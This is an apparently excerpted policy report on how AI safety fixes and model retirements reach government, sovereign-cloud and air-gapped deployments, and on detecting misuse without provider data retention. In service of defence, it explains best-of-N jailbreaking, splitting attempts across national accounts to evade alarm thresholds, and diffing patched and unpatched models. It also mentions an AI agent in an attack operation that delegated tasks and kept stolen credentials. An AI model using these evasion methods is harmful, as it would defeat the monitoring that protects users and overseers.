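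3. Transformative changes need notice 30 business days beforehand, which is about six weeks, and again 10 business days beforehand. Examples include a new AI feature that handles government data in a different way.

In an emergency, a company may make any of these changes first and provide the paperwork and assessment afterwards. The rules don't mention jailbreaks or safety classifiers, so how the categories apply to them is a matter of interpretation. A regular refresh of an existing filter looks routine, while a new model version looks adaptive. Sending government prompts to an outside company for screening would probably be transformative, though the emergency rule could apply if a jailbreak were already causing harm.

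FedRAMP can still make a provider wait longer or seek approval in advance as part of a formal plan to correct earlier failings. A change that moves a service into a different certification class needs a new assessment. Providers certified under the older track don't have to follow the new rules until January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June 1, so some may still be asking permission in December 2026.

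FedRAMP covers unclassified cloud services. Waits have been much longer on classified networks. Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its air-gapped cloud for top-secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to how long a filter would take, because it is for a new product and includes accreditation, hardware and all other work. It does show how old a model on such a network can become.

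In a January 9 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) called for the newest models to reach its users within 30 days of public release and made this a main criterion for buying models. The memo also lists security accreditation, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. A commentary on the memo, *Governance as a "Blocker"*, objects that this turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

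The 30-day target could deliver safety fixes sooner, because a new model often fixes flaws in earlier ones. But the 30 days start when the developer releases a model, and a flaw in an existing model may be known long before that. If the Department meets the target by dropping tests, it gives up the main safety advantage of approving each version itself. It could meet the target and keep the tests by starting them before public release, when the developer has a finished candidate.

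The European Union's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have them assessed against its requirements. A later change counts as a "substantial modification", and requires a new assessment, if it wasn't foreseen in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

How the AI Act affects a safety fix depends heavily on what the provider documented at the start. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, considers a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor replaces the tool's underlying model with a newer version, noticeably changing its accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such updates. A provider can therefore save time by describing in advance which filters and model versions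 it expects to replace, and which tests each replacement must pass.

These rules don't delay fixes yet, because they take effect on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot usually has no such assessment, so a jailbreak fix for it wouldn't trigger a new one.

The Act may nevertheless discourage some repairs to older systems. High-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*. Adding a filter might well leave the exemption intact, but replacing the model might end it, so a provider could put off a thorough repair. This risk follows from the exemption's wording, and there is no record so far of a provider delaying a repair for this reason.

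| Rule | Example of a fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, routine change | Regular filter update | Goes through without notice |
| FedRAMP, adaptive change | New model version in an approved service | Goes through, with notice afterwards |
| FedRAMP, transformative change | Screening by a new outside company | Delayed by 30 business days |
| FedRAMP, emergency | Any of these during an incident | Goes through, with notice and assessment afterwards |
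| EU AI Act, planned change | Replacement foreseen in the first assessment | Goes through |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Unplanned change that affects compliance | Blocked until a new assessment |
| US classified networks, Claude | Any new model version | Blocked until the government approves it |

### Carrying it in and installing it

If a courier visits an air-gapped ministry once a month, a fix finished on a random day will wait about 15 days on average and 30 at worst. An agreement to make an unscheduled trip for serious flaws would cut the wait to a day or two. Some isolated sites instead use a one-way gateway, which lets data in but not out. Such a site could receive a filter within hours, though its staff would have to confirm the installation by another route.

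Hardware can delay installation. The safest way to install a new model is to start it beside the old one, test it, and then move users across, which requires enough chips for both. If a model uses all eight of a site's chips, staff must stop the service to install the new version, and stop it again if they have to go back. A hospital might reasonably delay the update until a quiet night. If the new model needs twelve chips, the site can't run it until somebody buys more, however urgent the fix.

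Even a connected installation can fail in ways the customer can't repair. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) cover a September 2025 preview of Gemini on machines at the customer's site. According to the notes, installing a model might sometimes fail, in which case the customer should contact Google, and some measurements did not reach the monitoring system. Google may have fixed these faults since, but they show why a plan should include a support contact.

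A customer who has pinned a version causes a different kind of delay, because the fix is ready but the customer still has to agree to it. Microsoft keeps a released version's weights fixed, so a repair to the weights reaches these customers only when they move to a new version. A contract can reduce the problem by letting the customer pin the weights while the operator keeps updating the filters around them. Customers who need identical answers from month to month, perhaps for a clinical trial, may refuse even that. They should decide in advance how serious a flaw would have to be for them to move to a new version.

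### Confirming that it works

A message that the installation has finished shows only that the files are in place. To confirm the fix, someone should try the original attack on the live copy through the same route that users take, and check that the model still answers ordinary requests. The developer can't do this on a closed network, but it can send the ministry a set of test prompts and ask how many got through. That number doesn't reveal what the ministry uses the model for.

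If a site tries 20 attacks and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of similar attacks would succeed. With 300 failed attacks, the limit falls to about 1%. A short check after installation can therefore catch a filter that somebody forgot to switch on, but not verify a claim that the filter stops 99% of attacks.

Staff should also test whatever uses the model's output. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates each patient's surgical risk, and a second uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was adjusted to the old ratings, so it may now raise alarms too late or too often, even though nobody changed it. The maker of the first system may not know that the second exists, so only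 the hospital can run this test.

### Keeping the old version out

Routine operations can bring back an old version after a fix has been installed. Staff may restore a failed machine from a backup made before the fix, or the system may respond to rising demand by starting extra copies from a stored image that nobody updated. An attacker may also restore the old version deliberately, because its weaknesses are known.

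The usual defence is to give each update a version number that can only go up and have the device refuse any number lower than the one it has recorded. In the Raspberry Pi tests, this stopped both the out-of-date bundle and a second copy of the current one. It works only if an attacker can't reset the recorded number, and it doesn't show whether somebody is holding back newer updates. To detect that, each update needs an expiry date and the site needs a reliable clock, which an isolated network has to maintain itself.

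The rule also prevents a site from returning to the old version if the new one turns out to be faulty. The developer can get round this by signing the old version again under a higher version number. A ministry that receives its updates on disk would then have to wait for another delivery, unless the first disk already included a signed means of restoring the old version.

### Adding up the exposure

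The remaining danger can be measured by multiplying each group's share of use by the number of days it waited for a fix, then adding the results. This is a better measure than the share of users who have the fix, which developers like to report.

Suppose that 90% of a model's use gets a safety fix at once, 8% gets it after 30 days, and the last 2% gets it after 180 days. The average delay, weighted by use, is (0.08 × 30) + (0.02 × 180) = 2.4 + 3.6 = 6.0 days. This is as much exposure as if the whole service had gone unrepaired for six days, and the last 2% of use accounts for 60% of it.

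With these invented numbers, the developer would reduce exposure more by helping the slowest sites than by perfecting its own service. Cutting their delay from 180 days to 60 would save 2.4 days of exposure, the same as fixing the middle group instantly.

The sum treats every hour of use as equally dangerous, which is seldom true. Outsiders cannot try a jailbreak on a closed network used by a few hundred vetted staff. If that network's use were a tenth as risky as the rest, its contribution would fall from 3.6 days to 0.36, and the middle group would account for 87% of the total. A copy that controls equipment or handles weapons research might need a much higher weight. A developer should agree on the weights with its customers before an incident, when nobody has a reason to play down their own delay.

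### When publishing a fix makes things worse

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. With ordinary software, they compare the old and new versions to see what changed, then attack machines that still have the old one. With AI models, an attacker with access to both a repaired and an unrepaired service can send the same prompts to each and look for those that only the repaired one refuses. If the fix is a set of new written instructions, an attacker who manages to extract them can learn about the flaw more directly.

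The 8% and 2% in the example may therefore be in more danger the day after the fix than the day before. The risk is greatest for copies that get the fix late and are open to the public, such as one running a chatbot for citizens on a sovereign cloud. It is smaller for the ministry, because an outsider who learns of the flaw still can't reach its model. Downloaded open weights are a special problem because an attacker can keep an old copy forever and study it in private.

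Developers can reduce the danger by telling operators first and publishing the details once most public copies have the fix. But an operator told only that an update is "important" can't judge whether to call in staff at the weekend, and a secret shared with dozens of partners may soon leak. Advance notice can also lengthen the dangerous period. Under FedRAMP's rules for transformative changes, every agency customer would learn of the plan and its likely security effects six weeks before the repair. For a flaw that attackers could exploit, the emergency route is clearly better.

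### Why a site might be right to wait

All of this assumes that the fix is good. Sometimes it isn't, and a site that tests the fix before installing it, or waits for others to install it first, will avoid the damage.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, had passed the company's standard evaluations and done well in a small user trial. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, and that its launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway, finished the rollout on a Friday and began restoring the old version the following Monday. A local operator could have avoided the problem by waiting until that Monday, but would have approved the update if it had only rerun OpenAI's own tests.

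On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's review found that a bug in its automatic checker had let the file through, and that the company had not released such files in stages. If it had started with 1% of the machines, it might have crashed about 85,000 before halting the release.

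Many CrowdStrike customers had chosen to run an older version of the main program as a precaution. They received the bad file anyway, because their choice didn't cover that kind of update. A bank that pins a model's weights but lets the operator replace the filters has a similar gap. A bad filter probably wouldn't crash the bank's computers, but it could block every request. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when these files arrive.

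A site can decide how long to test an update by comparing the harm that testing prevents with the harm that delay causes. Suppose an update has a 2% chance of being faulty, and a faulty update would cause 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 units, so local tests that catch half of all faults prevent 1 unit. If the flaw that the update repairs causes 0.5 units of harm for each day it stays open, two days of testing cancel that benefit. The site should therefore test for at most two days before installing the update.

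The justified testing time depends heavily on the inputs. If attackers are already using the flaw and it causes 5 units of harm a day, the site can justify only about five hours. If the flaw causes 0.1 units a day, it can justify ten days. An isolated site may also suffer more from a bad update, because it can't reverse one as fast as OpenAI did. If that doubled the harm to 200 units, the justified time would rise from two days to four. But if the local tests repeat the developer's own, they will catch far fewer than half of the remaining faults, and even two days is too long.

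This argument strongly supports local testing but does little to justify very long delays. With the original numbers, a 180-day wait would be worthwhile only if the flaw did less than about 0.006 units of harm a day, so little that it hardly mattered. When a site takes months to install a fix, the time has usually been spent waiting on queues, deliveries and missing hardware, which does nothing to catch faults.

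Staged rollout gives cautious sites much of the benefit of waiting, with less delay. The developer installs the fix for 1% of its own users, watches for problems for a few hours, and then extends it to the rest, to the cloud regions and to national partners. The ministry's disk can be shipped during the rollout, so millions of people will have used the new version by the time it arrives. That use won't reveal faults that depend on the ministry's own language, hardware or connected systems, so its staff can spend their two days testing for those. If the flaw is too dangerous to leave open during that time, they can switch off the affected feature while they test.

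## Retiring an old model region by region

A site can install every new filter and still run weights with a known fault. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, stops changing a model's weights once the model is "generally available", meaning ready for ordinary business use. Later security patches to the software around the model don't affect its answers. Azure customers therefore get improved weights only in a new version.

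Some customers move early, and others stay on the old version until the provider forces them off. The provider usually deprecates the model first, which closes it to new customers, and later retires it, which ends the service for everyone. The retirement date is therefore the last date anyone can use the old weights through that provider.

Providers often retire models to save money or free up chips. Microsoft's policy is to bring new models to single-region deployments last, as older models retire and free up capacity. Providers can retire a model with no known fault while keeping a faulty one in service because its retirement date is a year away. For serious security or compliance problems, Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency, with less notice.

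### Azure Government's timetable

Azure Government is a separate cloud for US government customers, and it runs OpenAI's models in two regions, Arizona and Virginia. As of June 2026, Microsoft gave this timetable for models there:

1. A model launches in the commercial cloud, and Microsoft sets its retirement for 18 months later. The government copy normally gets the same date, even if it arrives later.
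2. After 12 months, Microsoft closes the model to new customers.
3. About 90 days before retirement, customers can test the replacement in the commercial cloud.
4. At least 60 days before retirement, Microsoft notifies customers who still use the old model. It warns them again at least 30 days before.
5. About 30 days before retirement, the replacement arrives in Azure Government.
6. At 18 months, the old model stops answering, and every request returns an error.

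If the replacement arrives in Azure Government too late to overlap with the old model for 30 days, Microsoft postpones the old model's retirement there. Microsoft tells commercial customers that it doesn't grant extensions. The government rule makes an interruption less likely, but it also keeps the old weights running longer when the replacement is late.

Thirty days may not be long enough for testing. An agency that needs six weeks has to do at least the first 12 days in the commercial cloud. If it can't send real records there, it has to write realistic substitutes, which may not expose the faults that matter most.

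The shared retirement date also shortens a model's life in the government cloud. A model that arrives two months late is available there for 16 months instead of 18. The commercial schedule for June 2026 gave several newer models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, only about 12 months, so the same delay would leave about 10.

The two clouds also differ in how they treat customers who take no action. In the commercial cloud, Microsoft normally upgrades pay-as-you-go deployments when the old model retires, and it can bring the replacement into a region that didn't have it. On March 31, 2026, it retired two versions of GPT-4o from single-region deployments and moved their users to GPT-5.1 in eight regions. Before that day, GPT-5.1 had not been available in any region as a pay-as-you-go, single-region deployment.

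In Azure Government, Microsoft upgrades a deployment only if it already offers the replacement model in the same region and deployment type. Otherwise the deployment stops working on the retirement date. This removes the old weights, but an agency that relied on them loses its service. In both clouds, customers with reserved capacity must move to the new model themselves.

An automatic upgrade can also go wrong. In June 2026, Azure Government listed GPT-5.1 as the replacement for o3-mini, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Microsoft warned that GPT-5.1 skips this reasoning unless the customer's code turns it on. An agency that accepted the upgrade without changing its code could have ended up with a model that reasoned less than the one it replaced.

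Microsoft's "Deprecated" label can also mislead anyone keeping an inventory, because it has two meanings. In Microsoft's documentation, it means that existing customers can still use the model, but in the API for checking a model's status, it means that the model has been retired. An automated inventory that applied the documentation's definition to the API's results would count retired models as live.

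### The same model, different dates

The table compares Microsoft's commercial schedule with its government schedule, both as of June 2026, for every OpenAI model on the government list.

| Model | Commercial retirement | Government retirement | Commercial replacement | Government replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | o4-mini | GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 |
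| GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | October 14, 2027 | None listed | None listed |
| GPT-4.1 mini | October 14, 2026 | October 14, 2027 | None listed | None listed |
| Three embedding models, used for search | April 15, 2027 | April 15, 2027 | None listed | None listed |
| GPT-5.1 | May 15, 2027 | May 15, 2027 | None listed | None listed |

Six of the eight models have the same retirement date in both clouds, which is good evidence that a separate government cloud doesn't need a slower schedule. The commercial date for GPT-4o was still in place in August, according to Private DevOps, a cloud-management company.

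Customers who leave a model on the same day don't necessarily move to the same replacement. Commercial users of GPT-4o were due to get GPT-5.1, while government users were due to get GPT-4.1, which is seven months older. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to resist an attack that worked on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, government users would still have been vulnerable after the move. The government did better with o3-mini. Its users were due to get GPT-5.1, while commercial users were due to get o4-mini, which was itself due to retire 75 days later.

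GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of fragmentation. Its retirement date in Azure Government is 30 months after the commercial launch, a year beyond the 18-month rule, and Microsoft gives no reason in its schedule. The overlap rule can hardly account for the extra year, because GPT-5.1 was already in Azure Government by April 2026.

A more likely reason is that Microsoft had chosen GPT-4.1 to replace GPT-4o in the government cloud. If GPT-4.1 had been retired there on its commercial date, agencies that moved to it on October 1 would have had to move again 13 days later. Microsoft also planned to keep customers' fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 (versions given extra training for a particular task) running in the commercial cloud until October 14, 2027. Since it would have to support the model until then anyway, extending the government date to the same day might take little extra work.

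A separate cloud can also retire a model sooner. Microsoft withdrew the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini from all government deployments on March 31, 2026. Commercial customers who used a multi-country zone or reserved capacity could keep both until October 1. Government clouds typically support only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap. Agencies therefore have less choice, but the developer has to test a fix on fewer old versions.

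OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions from its own service on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). That is three months after Azure retires GPT-4.1 for commercial customers and nine months before it does so for government customers. A customer with no residency requirement can therefore use GPT-4.1 for longer on OpenAI's worldwide service than on commercial Azure. Retirement dates would differ between providers even without demand for sovereign hosting.

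After January, Azure Government and the fine-tuned commercial copies may be among the last places where OpenAI's partners still run GPT-4.1. If someone then finds a flaw that only new weights can fix, OpenAI will have little reason to retrain the old model. Microsoft could add a filter or move the agencies to GPT-5.1 early. An agency that plans to use the whole extra year should ask which Microsoft would do, and how quickly.

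### How far the government cloud trails

Azure Government gets new models later than the commercial cloud, although the delay varies a lot. In July 2025, Microsoft still didn't offer GPT-4.1 there, which had launched commercially in April. According to Microsoft, GPT-5.6 launched commercially on July 9, 2026. It reached Azure Government 62 days later, on September 9, as announced in Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

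GPT-6 Astra had begun to reach commercial cloud customers six days earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. GPT-5.6 was apparently still the newest OpenAI model in Azure Government, so the best model there had launched commercially 131 days before the best one in the commercial cloud.

Isolation doesn't explain this delay well, because Microsoft has moved faster in its most isolated clouds. GPT-5.2 launched commercially on December 11, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It reached the air-gapped Secret and Top Secret clouds 35 days later, on January 15, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026). GPT-4 had taken 18 months to reach the top-secret cloud. Microsoft credits customer demand for the faster release, and it had presumably done much of the groundwork for the earlier models.

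Agencies that weren't tied to Azure Government could get GPT-5.6 sooner. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered it to them in August through ChatGPT Enterprise, under its existing FedRAMP authorisation. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that two of the three GPT-5.6 models also reached AWS's government cloud that month. These services may not meet all the security requirements that Azure Government does, but their earlier availability shows that federal rules alone didn't cause the whole 62-day wait.

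Waiting for a new model also delays exposure to any new dangers it brings. Nextgov/FCW notes that agencies got GPT-5.6 weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. An agency that received GPT-5.6 in September had two months of other customers' experience to learn from.

### When there is nothing to move to

A retirement date does little for safety if the customer has no acceptable replacement. The customer may lose the service, accept a weaker model, or send its data somewhere it had promised not to. This problem is most common where the hosting requirement is narrowest.

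Bagatka (2026), in *Availability timeline for GPT-5.4-mini*, described a case that involved the whole EU. In April, Bagatka's team was using GPT-4.1 mini in Microsoft's European zone, and the model was due to retire in October. Microsoft offered the faster GPT-5.4 mini in its global service and its US zone but not yet in the European one, although a March announcement had included Europe. GPT-5 mini was available but much slower for the team's work. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that Europe was on the roadmap but couldn't promise that GPT-5.4 mini would arrive there before October.

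Multi-country zones have since done better, though not steadily:

- GPT-5.6 was available in data zones on its first day in July, when Microsoft also opened an Asia-Pacific zone, according to Microsoft.
- GPT-6 Astra launched in September only in the global service and the US zone, according to Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).
- GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November in the global service and the US, European and Asia-Pacific zones, according to Microsoft (2026).

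None of these launches included a single-region option. Customers who need a zone may now get a new model on the same day as everyone else, but those who need hosting in one country still have to wait. Zones also cost more. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8.00 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of ordinary input in the global service, $8.80 in the US zone, and $9.60 in the other two.

Commercial customers also face retirements without a listed replacement. In December 2026, KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* counted 29 models on the commercial schedule that would stop working within eight weeks, only nine of which had a listed replacement. Fifteen of the 29 were generally available, so at least six of those had no listed replacement, even though Microsoft aims to name a successor 90 to 120 days ahead. A missing replacement on the schedule is therefore weak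 evidence that local hosting has caused a gap. The evidence is stronger when Microsoft already sells a model elsewhere but does not offer it in the customer's region.

### Keeping the work in one country

*Clarification needed* (Ammann, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes this from the view of a customer in Switzerland. In May, Ammann's organisation was using GPT-4o for live work in Microsoft's Switzerland North region. The model was approaching retirement, and Ammann could find no equivalent successor that would process requests in the same region. Microsoft's schedule listed GPT-5.1 as the replacement, but the forum's answers included no commitment to offer it there.

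Ammann had roughly four choices:

1. **Move to GPT-4.1 in Switzerland.** The data would stay in the country, but GPT-4.1 was also close to retirement.
2. **Wait for an automatic upgrade.** Microsoft might bring GPT-5.1 to the region on the day GPT-4o retired, as it had in the eight regions in March. But seven of those were in the US and one was in Sweden, and the Swiss team would have had no chance to test GPT-5.1 there first.
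3. **Reserve capacity in Switzerland.** A volunteer moderator suggested this as a fallback that keeps processing local. It costs money and still depends on Microsoft offering a suitable model for reserved capacity there.
4. **Use a newer model in an EU region.** This would solve the model problem, but the requests would leave Switzerland.

Ammann expected to choose GPT-4.1 "to gain some additional time" and then perhaps move to an EU region, which would mean losing Swiss data residency. Under the June schedule, GPT-4o was due to retire on October 1 and GPT-4.1 on October 14, so switching would add 13 days. If GPT-4o's retirement date in Switzerland was as early as the one Australian customers saw, switching would add about four months.

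In Australia, GPT-4o was due to retire on June 3, 2026. On April 14, 50 days earlier, Fernando (2026) asked in *Azure OpenAI Australia East Standard* which model would replace it in that region. A Microsoft moderator replied that retirements always come with a designated replacement and that the region would keep its service, but a volunteer moderator said Microsoft hadn't publicly confirmed a successor and advised opening a support ticket. The volunteer's answer was safer to plan around, because Microsoft warns in its written policy that successive versions might not be available in the same regions.

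The Asia-Pacific zone opened about five weeks after that June date. Australian customers could use it to get GPT-5.6 only if their rules allowed processing elsewhere in the region.

For safety, the choice between an older local model and a newer one abroad depends on who can use the model. If a Swiss bank uses GPT-4.1 only to summarise documents for its own staff, better resistance to jailbreaks will make little difference, and keeping client records in the country may matter more. If the bank uses the same model in a public chatbot, strangers can attack it, so the newer model's resistance matters much more. The bank could send public questions that contain no client data to the newer model in the EU and process client records with the older one in Switzerland. It would then have to test both models and reliably keep client data out of the questions it sends abroad.

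A customer that divides its work like this should also check where each service runs. In a March 2026 table for one of its prompt-building tools, Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 mini as available in France, Germany and Norway, but used brackets to show that the tool used a service in another region. A bank that missed the brackets could send client records abroad while believing it had chosen the local option.

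## Detecting misuse when data may not leave the customer or the country

Customers who want their data kept in one country often also want the provider to keep no copy of it. Under zero data retention, a provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. This protects the customer if someone later breaks into the provider's systems or a court demands its records. But it also removes the records a developer would search to find misuse spread over many requests.

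### Misuse that no single request reveals

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker rewords the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this attack as one reason to keep records. If each attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.995^300, or about 22%, so the attacker has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Nearly every request looks like a minor violation that the model refused when it is judged alone.

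The attacker's pattern is obvious when the requests are viewed together. Suppose a classifier gives a mild warning on 1% of ordinary requests and on 20% of the attacker's. A single warning proves little, but over 300 requests an ordinary user would collect about 3 and the attacker about 60. A developer could catch this attacker by counting each user's warnings, without keeping any text.

Counting fails when each request looks innocent on its own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might reasonably ask either question, so software has to read both conversations to judge whether they belong to one attack.

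Real operations can be more complicated. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Deleting records immediately also prevents a developer from checking for past misuse. After Amazon's researchers reported the Fable 5 flaw in June, a developer with 30 days of records could have searched them for anyone who had already used the technique. A developer without records could only have watched for new attempts.

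Keeping the records in separate national stores also makes it harder to detect an attacker who works across countries. Suppose the attacker spreads the 300 attempts over ten accounts in ten countries, 30 in each. The chance of success in any one country is about 14%, but the overall chance is still 78%. An alarm that goes off at 100 similar attempts would catch the attacker in a combined log but not in any of the national ones. Lowering the threshold to 25 would catch them in every country, but it would also flag programmers who rerun the same test.

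### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on every platform that offered them. Customers with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they used these models, but could keep it for older models such as Opus 4.8. Consumer accounts didn't change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

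By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company described "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. But it called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

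The rule caused particular trouble at AWS. Its Bedrock service sells access to models from many developers, and until June it had not shared customers' prompts with any of them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that, at launch, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which allowed AWS to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for human review. AWS's launch post warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary."

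Anthropic's account was different. An early version of its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which refers to June 9 in the present tense, states that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. If that statement was there in June, the two companies were giving customers contradictory descriptions of the same service. But Anthropic may have added the statement later without changing the tense.

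The current arrangement matches Anthropic's version. According to AWS's Bedrock guide *Data retention*, AWS keeps the content for up to 30 days, and its own staff do any human review. AWS doesn't share content with the developer. The old sharing setting still exists, but AWS labels it "legacy" and treats it the same as the new one.

The guide doesn't date this change, but AWS had probably made it by early November, and perhaps much earlier. The guide's examples include Fable 5.1, which Anthropic added to the rule on August 31, but not Fable 5.2, which followed on November 9. It is unclear whether any customer's prompts left AWS in June, when Fable 5 was on Bedrock for only three days before Anthropic suspended it.

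Anthropic eased its data retention rule in September but did not abolish it, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists at least 30 days' retention as the default for six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible organisations can use the three Fable models with zero data retention, but only for their own internal applications. Anthropic still screens their requests as they arrive, and it may withdraw the exception, for instance after misuse. It intends the exception to last only until these customers move to a new system that keeps the records in their own storage.

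### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI presented its alternative first. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The idea is to let software read related conversations together while keeping OpenAI's staff from seeing them. The consultancy Convective describes the storage steps, drawing on OpenAI's implementation guide, in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. For a customer with zero data retention, the process runs as follows:

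1. OpenAI's existing classifiers check each request as it arrives.
2. If a classifier refers a request for more checking, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer.
3. It writes them to the customer's own storage, on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is but no copy.
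4. Automated systems look for patterns across related records.
5. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert.
6. The customer investigates with its own records. It can share some with OpenAI to appeal against a decision or help an investigation.

When a customer uses its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open a record. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps those for its staff to check because the law requires it to report apparent cases.

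If a customer ignores an alert, OpenAI can still use the category and severity to decide whether to take enforcement action, though it may have to decide without knowing whether the customer was running an authorised security test.

Sampling limits what the system can find later. Suppose a classifier flags neither conversation in Houze's example, and the sampling rule stores 5% of unflagged conversations. The chance that it stores both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With complete records for 30 days, both would be available. The 5% figure is invented, but at any sampling rate well below 100%, the system is much less likely to store a linked pair than a single conversation.

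OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 22, according to Convective. OpenAI's current data rules cite an appendix to the white paper it promised for September, so it has produced that paper. The rules now list Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers, who have to set up their own storage.

The same rules let OpenAI retain more data in two ways. After written notice, it can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer. It can then store that customer's content encrypted on its own machines, without human review unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. An approved customer therefore has a strong promise of zero data retention for current models, but that promise may not cover later ones.

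### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system on September 1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the company's work with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. OpenAI's preview had appeared only 13 days earlier, so most of this work must have come before the preview.

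The system has three parts, and the customer chooses which to turn on: storage in its own cloud account, its own encryption keys, and fully automated review. With all three on, it works like this:

1. Anthropic's service, or the cloud company's, screens each request as it arrives.
2. The prompts and answers go into the customer's cloud storage. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
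3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.
4. When they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can feed it into the software it already uses for other alerts.
5. The customer's own staff open the underlying records and decide what happened.

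When a customer buys the model through Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the detection and the data stays in that company's environment. Otherwise, Anthropic runs it. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storing and moving the data.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system had entered public beta by November 24. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google. Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come, so a customer there who needs zero data retention for Fable depends on the temporary exception.

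Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer but, unlike OpenAI, doesn't say that it receives a category and severity itself. It also doesn't give a deadline for answering a Safety Case or say what happens if nobody does. The filters on individual requests keep working, but an attack that only the wider analysis can detect might continue until someone at the customer reads the alert.

| | Anthropic's default for Fable | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all parts on |
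|---|---|---|---|
| Place of storage | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's own storage | Customer's own storage |
| Records kept | All prompts and answers | Referred or sampled ones | Prompts and answers in a rolling window |
| Holder of the keys | Provider; eligible customers can add their own | Customer's key needed as well as OpenAI's, if the customer uses its own | Customer |
| What the developer receives | Flagged conversations, but not from Bedrock | Category and severity | Unclear |
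| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic staff, or AWS staff on Bedrock | Customer | Customer |
| If the customer does nothing | Reviewers can still act | OpenAI can still act on the signal | Filters keep working; no further step described |

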